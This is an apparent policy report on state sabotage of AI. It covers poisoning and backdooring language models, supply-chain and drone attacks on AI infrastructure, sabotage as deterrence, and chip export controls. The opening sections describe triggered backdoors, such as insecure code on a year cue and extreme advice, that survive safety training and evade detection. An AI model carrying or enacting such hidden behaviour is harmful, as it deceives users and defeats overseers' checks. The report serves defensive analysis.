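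A developer can look for poison in the training data instead. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When 3.125 per cent was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation.

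Checking random samples of the training data would not work against an attack as small as Souly and colleagues'. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a training set of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 million documents, and a random sample of 100 would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. The developer would have to screen every document, and even that might fail. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2026 experiment, *Phantom Transfer*, in which a model that checked the data missed the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

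Defenders can also examine the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Because models tend to memorise some of their training data, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and checks whether those strings change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in five.

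The models in Microsoft's tests had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Other methods might at least give testers clues about a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied one to a copy of a sleeper-agent model that responded to a tag containing the word "deployment". The method produced phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None set off the behaviour, but a human investigator could have guessed the trigger's subject from them.

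Researchers can also watch for a backdoor taking effect without knowing its trigger. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple detector that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments with sleeper agents, such probes scored a backdoored response higher than a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody knows whether the probes would work on models trained to evade them.

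Mahmood's claim that backdoors are "nearly impossible to detect" is therefore too strong for simple backdoors in small models, though it may be right about subtler ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research programme that the US intelligence agencies began in 2019 to detect backdoors. The programme's methods worked best on smaller models. The report describes securing large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation to trigger a backdoor.

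*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that whoever trains certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace, even for someone who can read every weight. The proof covers a large class of simpler networks and a backdoor that makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs. It does not establish that a spy could hide in a language model an instruction to write insecure code. Still, a customer who receives a model from an untrusted developer cannot assume it has no backdoor because an inspection found none.

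A planted goal is much easier to find with access to the model's weights and training data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* cites an experiment in which auditors found one only when they had both. Unlike the developer, a government department that buys access to a closed model usually has neither.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues could reduce the threat but could not be certain that a model was clean afterwards. Specialised methods have done better than the safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. In the models researchers tested, it improved backdoor removal without requiring them to know the trigger.

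Researchers may be able to switch off a backdoor if they can locate its mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that changed language after a trigger. Switching off some internal features stopped the change, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that similar backdoors, in models with up to 24 billion weights, mostly used the components that normally handle language. Removing these components could therefore damage abilities the owner wants to keep.

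A developer could also go back to a copy from before the poisoning, or remove the bad data and train again. Retraining a frontier model might take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the saboteur would have slowed the rival even if the backdoor never did anything.

### From laboratory backdoors to one a state could use

A state would need a backdoor that does something useful, works reliably and survives the rest of the developer's process. Each of the main experiments demonstrates part of this.

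| Experiment | Access the researchers had | Condition | Behaviour | Survived later safety training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, initial training | A few hundred documents in the training data | A fixed phrase | Writes gibberish | Not tested |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Full control of training | The year in the prompt | Writes insecure code | Yes |
| Lamerton and Roger | Control of the last stage of training | Extreme views that favour one politician | Encourages extreme action | Not tested |

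None of these studies shows an outsider with limited access planting a behaviour that would be useful to a spy and that survives the developer's later training. None used a current frontier model. A model with one trillion weights would be 77 times as large as the biggest one Souly and colleagues trained.

A saboteur would also have to keep the backdoor from activating by accident. In Lamerton and Roger's test of a simple backdoor, the model at one point gave the planted response to 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, and more training reduced this to 1 per cent. On a service that handles a million requests a day, 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 strange answers, and somebody would soon notice. A rarer trigger would help, but the saboteur would then need a way to feed it to the victim's copy of the model.

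The plan works only if every requirement is met. The poisoned data has to pass the filters, the behaviour has to survive later training, testers have to miss it, the victim has to use the model for sensitive work, and the trigger has to occur there. Using invented figures, if each had an independent 50 per cent chance, the whole plan would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent each, about 33 per cent. Poisoning web pages is cheap, so a state might accept the lower odds and try repeatedly, but it would be less willing to risk a valuable spy inside a laboratory at those odds.

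The saboteur could test the trigger in a publicly sold model by posing as a customer. Testing it would be much harder in a version on a classified military network, especially if the armed forces had trained that version further.

Coding models are probably the most valuable target. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional Chinese operation in 2028 that poisons an American coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the agent for nine months before anyone finds out. The flaws would stay in their software after the developer withdrew the model. The scenario assumes that the model can recognise its targets accurately and that neither human reviewers nor other AI tools notice the extra flaws. Having models from different developers check each other's code would make such an operation harder.

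On this evidence, an outsider could probably plant a simple backdoor in a model whose developer filters its data poorly. Planting a dependable, useful one in a closed frontier model is much harder, and a state would probably need an insider or deep access to the developer's network. A state that controls the developer faces fewer obstacles, because it can test and adjust the backdoor before releasing the model.

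### No confirmed case of state sabotage

No state sabotage of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed. Despite the title of his paper, Mahmood names no case in which China has done it. He writes that China "may soon" attempt to tamper with models, and his example of successful poisoning is Pliny's, which had a Chinese target.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Banerjee points out in a blog post that victims are reluctant to admit to sabotage and attackers have no reason to advertise it. Victims might also fail to recognise it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop hidden weaknesses when they learn misleading shortcuts from their data, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. A developer that found that its model responded strangely to an unusual phrase might have no way to tell whether anyone had planted that behaviour.

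States have used software to sabotage other technology, as when the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. But Banerjee and Aarne think attempts to degrade models are unlikely while AI is not yet essential to weapons development and the United States and China are not in an urgent race. They expect the incentive to grow as armed forces come to rely on the models. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and industry and government leaders to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security testing.

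According to Mahmood, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, has named model poisoning and insider threats among the concerns that have delayed the American military's adoption of AI. A hostile state benefits from that delay even if it hasn't poisoned any models.

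## Attacking chips, software suppliers and data centres

A saboteur who cannot tamper with a model directly can attack the chips, software or buildings it depends on. A few suppliers serve nearly every developer, so one successful attack could do a lot of damage. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Developers also share free software such as PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks. Data centres are more numerous but very expensive. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI computing capacity, largely because of the chips. At that rate, a 200-megawatt site would cost about $10 billion.

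In August 2018, staff at the chipmaker TSMC accidentally spread a variant of the WannaCry computer worm through its factories when they installed software on a new machine. TSMC needed about three days to recover and expected the incident to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3 per cent. A deliberate attack could do more harm, but some of it might fall on the attacking state. Chinese phone makers, for example, also use TSMC's chips.

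### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In the first days of the war, another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes cut power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn adds that this was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict.

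Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that the Bahrain strike was meant to establish what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, and news organisations reported that it used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, but nobody has shown publicly that the damaged buildings did any of this work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the sites targets by running military work on commercial infrastructure. Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave a different motive in April, when it claimed to have struck two American technology companies, Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. Its statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), presents the attacks as a response to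 the killing of Iranians.

Much of the damage remained six months later. The table combines service counts from Hindustan Times with AWS's 15 September announcements, which Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported.

| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Direct hits on two facilities in March | A nearby strike in March, then disruption of a second zone in April |
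| Services in September | More than 130 still disrupted, five restored | 140 still disrupted, five restored |
| Data that AWS could not recover | Anything stored only in one of the three zones | Anything stored only in the Bahrain region |
| Outlook | AWS was replacing equipment and promised an update within months | AWS promised an update in early 2027 |

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least two failing would be about 0.03 per cent. In a war the failures are not independent, because the same enemy can attack every zone. Bahrain lost a second zone within weeks of the first. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere by then, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s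 AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

The strikes hit ordinary cloud sites, not centres for training frontier models, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attack on AI development would achieve. But AI data centres have the same weaknesses and are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, pointed out after the strikes that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling units, without hitting the servers.

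Ukraine has since hit sites that did hold AI hardware. In October 2026 its drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips. Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so any that the drones destroyed would be hard to replace. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain, and the A100 is an old design from 2020.

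### How the Gulf's AI projects responded

The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. After the Iranian attacks, officials began to redesign it as a network of data centres across the country, according to sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They are also considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and may put the most sensitive data underground or inside mountains, NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going to plan.

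Construction has continued on the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's data centre division expects to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. But OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had not signed a lease by September, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found similar persistence and caution elsewhere in the Gulf. Work on more than $100 billion of AI construction projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. In September Microsoft announced it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Tahir Gok, a Gulf data-centre consultant, said the boards of several international developers had become more reluctant to commit further money. He also warned against blaming the war for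 every delay, since equipment was scarce worldwide and developers were waiting to see whether the Gulf would attract enough customers.

Iran is still trying to scare off investors. In October the speaker of its parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gives money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. The same month, UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* reported that Iran's security chief had warned that AI facilities could come under attack in a new conflict with the United States.

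### Hidden controls in chips

Saboteurs can also use a hardware backdoor, a hidden circuit or instruction that gives an outsider access to a chip or changes how the chip behaves under a chosen condition. They could put the backdoor in the chip's design, add it at the factory, or hide it in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Firmware is the easiest of these to change because manufacturers send out updates after selling the chip. A hidden circuit has to be in place before production starts, and no update can remove it.

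A remote shut-off, often called a kill switch, disables a chip on command. It would not work on an isolated network, where the command could not reach the chip. A manufacturer could instead build chips that stop working unless the owner regularly installs a new licence code, but the owner would then know about the control.

A subtler backdoor could make chips fail slightly more often, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary faults. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, so an extra failure or two a day would be hard to notice.

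The country whose companies design the chips is best placed to install such controls, and for AI chips that is mostly the United States. It could probably use a shut-off only once, since every foreign customer would then look for another supplier. The control would therefore be valuable in a war, but using it at any other time would be very costly in lost sales.

### China's questions about the H20

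In 2025 China publicly raised concerns about possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export controls. The US government stopped its sale in April and agreed in July to let it resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the possible backdoors. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

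Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that the chips had no kill switches either and should not have any. He argued that hackers could find and use any hidden control, whoever had built it. He distinguished such controls from tools that owners choose to turn on, such as a service for wiping a lost phone.

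The regulator published no technical evidence. It may have had other reasons to discourage sales, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial is plausible because the discovery of a backdoor would ruin its business abroad, but the company would probably have said the same if an American agency had secretly required one. A customer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the chip, because a chip, like a model, has too many possible inputs to try them all.

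Although the suspicion was unproven, Chinese authorities urged companies in August to avoid the H20, and Nvidia told some of its suppliers to suspend work on it, according to press reports. A supplier can therefore lose its market through fear of sabotage, even if nobody has tampered with its products.

### Tampering with shared software

Software attacks are cheaper than either of these, and outsiders have already used them against tools that AI developers use. A developer who installs one package usually also installs dozens of others that it depends on, and an attacker who takes over any of them can run code on the developer's machines.

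In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly version, a daily test release, relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store of software for the Python programming language. The standard installation tool gave priority to PyPI, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. It collected system information, the user's files and SSH keys, which let a person log in to other computers. It then sent them out disguised as routine requests to look up internet addresses. People downloaded the malicious package more than 2,300 times. PyTorch removed torchtriton from the nightly version's requirements and took over the name on PyPI.

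The attackers did not need to break into PyTorch's own systems, and the ordinary release of PyTorch was unaffected. The package took only small files, so it could not have copied a frontier model, but a stolen SSH key might have let someone log in to a server that held one. A laboratory can avoid this kind of attack by installing packages only from its own checked copies.

No government attributed the PyTorch attack to a state, and someone who claimed responsibility said it was security research. But states do use the same method. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers broke further into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, fewer than 1 per cent of those customers. A state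 that wanted to reach one AI laboratory could likewise infect thousands of organisations and ignore the rest, although each extra victim would make discovery more likely.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage can help keep the peace by deterring states from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state close to building it would threaten every other state, whether it controlled the result or lost control of it. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and they could do so because spying on an AI project and damaging it are easier than protecting it. In the writers' view, no state would make the attempt, because each knows the others would react this way.

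Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The three believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They want states to spare ordinary AI services and to agree in advance on a scale of escalating responses, so nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

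| Step | Example | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI developer's internal messages | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, or making chips fail more often | A disappointing model or unreliable equipment |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or attacking a data centre's power or cooling | An obvious attack, perhaps by an unknown party |
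| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station | Destruction, and usually the attacker's identity |
| Wider hostilities | Hitting many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI | A war, or the threat of one |

How reliable would the sabotage have to be? Let B be the value of dominance to the state that seeks it, K the cost of its project, and s the chance that rivals stop the project. Leaving aside any further punishment, the state expects to gain

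(1 − s) × B − K,

which is negative only if s is greater than 1 − K/B. If dominance is worth ten times what the project costs, rivals must have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. To do so they have to detect the project, decide to act and then succeed. If those three steps are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 97 per cent. The threat of wider hostilities would lower these figures by adding to the cost of trying, but only if the state believed it.

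### Whether rivals can see a project

A large data centre is easy to find. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site of Stargate UAE, and two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. A state that watched only the largest data centres could also miss a project whose new method needed less compute. Jason Ross Arnold argues in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

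Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. If 5 of 100 large AI projects were bids for dominance, and spies judged each project correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would identify 4 or 5 of the bids but also accuse 9 or 10 of the 95 harmless projects. About two-thirds of the accused projects would be harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce this problem, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied with the rules. They call the idea speculative. A state would also have to open its most valuable laboratories to an inspection system that its rivals trusted, and it might suspect that the system was being used for spying.

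### Whether the damage lasts

The Gulf strikes show that cheap drones can put a data centre out of service for more than six months, which is long enough to matter in AI, where a lead of several months is large. A developer attacked in peacetime could probably rebuild faster than AWS, which was trying to repair its sites in a region where the fighting had not fully stopped.

A developer would also lose less than AWS's customers did if it kept copies of its work. An attack would destroy some of its chips, but it could carry on with the rest. If its compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, as the compute used to train frontier models has, losing a share x of its chips sets it back by

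12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln(5) months.

Losing a fifth of its chips would delay a large project by less than two months, losing half would delay it by about five months, and losing nine-tenths by about 17 months. To stop the project for good, a saboteur would need to hit most of its sites and keep hitting them as the developer rebuilt.

An attacker may not know whether it has succeeded. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's Bahrain data centre, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on AWS's status page. A state that believed its own exaggerated reports might stop attacking too soon and let a dangerous project finish.

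Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cannot protect themselves well enough. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. In response to a real attack, however, the UAE is considering both fortification and dispersal. A project spread over many sites is harder to destroy, though training one model across distant sites is slower and more complicated.

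### Whether the conflict stays limited

The drone strikes cannot show whether a state could attack a data centre without starting a war, because wars were already under way in both places. Iran was also not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it struck American-owned computers in the UAE and Bahrain, which was less provocative than attacking American soil. Russia and Ukraine have each hit the other's data centres, so the prospect of retaliation in kind did not restrain them, but countries that are already bombing each other have less to lose by hitting one more target. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centres in peacetime, which is the case that matters most for MAIM.

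Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow an AI race, but objects that this depends on the projects staying vulnerable to hackers. It argues that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Developers have good reasons to improve their security anyway, since many defences against sabotage also protect against theft. A state that followed Covino and Delaney's advice to protect its unreleased models would therefore weaken deterrence that relies on cyberattacks and other sabotage short of missile strikes.

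Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training is unpredictable, so a victim may put a bad result down to chance. But then the victim has no reason to stop, and will try again. To deter the victim, the saboteur would have to admit responsibility, and would then lose its access and risk retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it would be enough for every state to know that the others were ready to act, but a state might doubt this if it had never knowingly suffered an attack.

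Iran's threats are a partial test of whether fear alone can stop AI projects. They have made investors more cautious and complicated the UAE's plans, but most construction has continued. Commercial developers can invest elsewhere, so they should be easier to deter than a government that believes its survival depends on building superintelligence first.

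## How semiconductor export controls change the threat

Covino and Delaney's fifth premise is that limits on chip sales make American models more tempting to steal. The limits also reduce what a thief could do with a stolen copy and encourage companies to put chips in third countries, where the data centres may be less well protected.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department regulates chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls are meant to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The early history in the table comes mainly from a Romanian news report, *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, and the December 2024 entry comes from Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls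 on Advanced Computing* (2024).

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Set the first broad limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to cover chips designed to fall just below them, and extended them to parts of the Middle East and to Chinese companies operating abroad |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and more chipmaking equipment |
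| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world, but announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then agreed in July to let them resume |
| December 2025 | Cleared Nvidia's more powerful H200 for sale to China |
| June 2026 | Required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners its two most advanced models |
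| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licence applications with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its US sales and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

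By May 2026 the US government had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Almost a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having alleged military links. But a Commerce official told Congress in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals therefore added far fewer chips to China's supply than the number approved.

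The November rule covers rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company would be a data centre's main remote user. Companies that read the old rules more narrowly may have broken them.

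The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the customer has no connection with China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS is taking comments until 18 January 2027, so it could still change the details.

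### Building with too few chips

In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He expected Huawei's capacity to remain too small for at least three years.

If a training run took three months on 200,000 chips, the same run on 16,000 would take

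3 × (200,000 ÷ 16,000) = 37.5 months.

The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so by the end of a three-year training run, the leading developers would be using more than 100 times as much. DeepSeek would therefore train a smaller model instead of waiting for the large one, whereas a thief would get the large model at once.

This doesn't settle whether controls make theft more worthwhile, because they also reduce the benefit of having the model. The table uses invented scores to compare a stolen model with the best one the state could build itself.

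| Situation | Benefit of the stolen model | Benefit of the state's own model | What theft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Few chips, for a task that needs few copies | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Few chips, for a task that needs many copies | 20 | 12 | 8 |

With these figures, export controls more than double the value of stealing a model when a task needs only a few copies, and roughly halve it when the task needs many. The fifth premise is therefore true for some uses of a stolen model and may be false for others.

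### How many copies a thief could run

The number of copies that can work at the same time is

copies = chips × output per chip ÷ output per copy.

Suppose that the stolen model has one trillion weights and uses all of them for every token. A chip that performs 200 trillion useful operations a second would then produce about 100 tokens a second. If each copy needs 50 tokens a second, the number of copies is

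200,000 × 100 ÷ 50 = 400,000 with the chips Liang wanted, and

16,000 × 100 ÷ 50 = 32,000 with the chips Huawei could supply.

The second number is 12.5 times smaller. A faster chip or a smaller model would change both totals but not the ratio between them.

The next table applies the same assumptions to four uses. It allows 16 chips for one hacking operation because the model's weights would barely fit on ten, even though the operation needs only as much output as four chips can produce.

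| Use | Copies at once | Chips needed | Compared with 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking operation with eight agents, like the July 2026 attack on Taiwan | 8 | 16 | 0.1 per cent |
| A hundred such operations | 800 | 400 | 2.5 per cent |
| As many research and engineering agents as Anthropic runs on its main platform | 30,000 | 15,000 | 94 per cent |
| An assistant for a million officials working at the same time | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 31 times as many |

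A few copies of a model can be enough for espionage. Once a model has found a flaw in a widely used program, hackers can exploit it against many targets without running the model again. A spy agency might also have only a few networks it badly wants to enter. The chip shortage would hardly affect the search for such flaws or the attacks on those few networks.

Large-scale research by AI agents is harder to run on the available chips. The estimate of 15,000 chips assumes that every agent works constantly, but Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. If the agents doing the research waited as much, 3,000 chips might be enough. Researchers would still need chips for experiments, and the model's owner would have a larger supply. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give its automated research intern about eight times as much effective compute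 as DeepSeek has in total.

Liang's figures probably understate the computing power the Chinese government could use. He was discussing training, and Huawei had offered the 16,000 chips to one company, out of about 750,000 that Huawei expected to make in 2026 (about 2 per cent). A government that had stolen an important model could take chips from other customers, and China also has Nvidia chips. Most other countries would face a worse shortage, since the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A small state could run a hacking campaign with a stolen model, but it would struggle to give the model to its whole civil service, even without restrictions on its chip purchases.

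The type of chip matters as well as the number. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so a chip with fast memory can run a model well even if it is slow at arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 could do only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic, but it read from memory faster. That made it poor for training a rival model but much better for running a stolen one. If American officials were worried only about theft, selling the H20 was a bad compromise, because it left China's developers with a strong reason to want a finished model and gave them suitable hardware for running it.

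### Smuggled and rented chips

A company that lacks chips can also smuggle or rent them, which makes theft less valuable. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If each chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, that sum would buy up to 50,000 chips, about three times as many as Huawei could offer DeepSeek.

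The Associated Press reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Buying advanced chips for a data centre in Singapore did not require an American licence before November 2026. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with the controls. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny notes in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) that the listing does not state that any diversion took place.

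Renting remote access to AI chips may now be one of China's main sources of computing power. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The estimate predates the latest restrictions.

The US government believes that Moonshot used one of these routes to train Kimi K3, its leading model. Transformer reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. The United States does not allow the sale of Blackwell chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim about Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group, based on his own research. Neither claim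 involves stolen weights. If these claims are right, Chinese companies responded to the controls mainly by finding other ways to get American hardware, and got enough of it to train strong models of their own.

This makes the November rule important for the fifth premise. If the rule works, Chinese developers will find it harder to build models, so stealing them will become more valuable. But the rule may do little to stop them from running a stolen model. A thief would probably use chips at home rather than rented machines, because the data centre's owner could inspect or copy the stolen weights. A thief who did rent machines could use up to about 750 H100s without the data centre crossing the threshold, enough to run 1,500 copies on the earlier assumptions.

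### Whether theft rose after 2022

If the fifth premise is right, theft should have become more common after October 2022. The chip industry provides a partial test because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, which gives China a similar reason to steal the knowledge behind it. The dates below come from company statements, court cases and indictments, and some of the allegations remain unproven.

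| What someone took or allegedly took | When | When it became widely known | Who stood to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for ASML's chip-printing machines | By 2015 | 2018 | XTAL, a competitor set up by former employees |
| Samsung's process for making memory chips | 2016 | 2023 | CXMT, a Chinese memory maker |
| Plans of a Samsung chip factory | 2018–2019 | 2023 | A planned copy of the factory in Xi'an, China |
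| Google's designs for AI supercomputers | 2022–2023 | 2024 | The engineer's own companies in China |
| Technical data from ASML | Not disclosed | 2023 | Not disclosed; the suspect was an employee in China |
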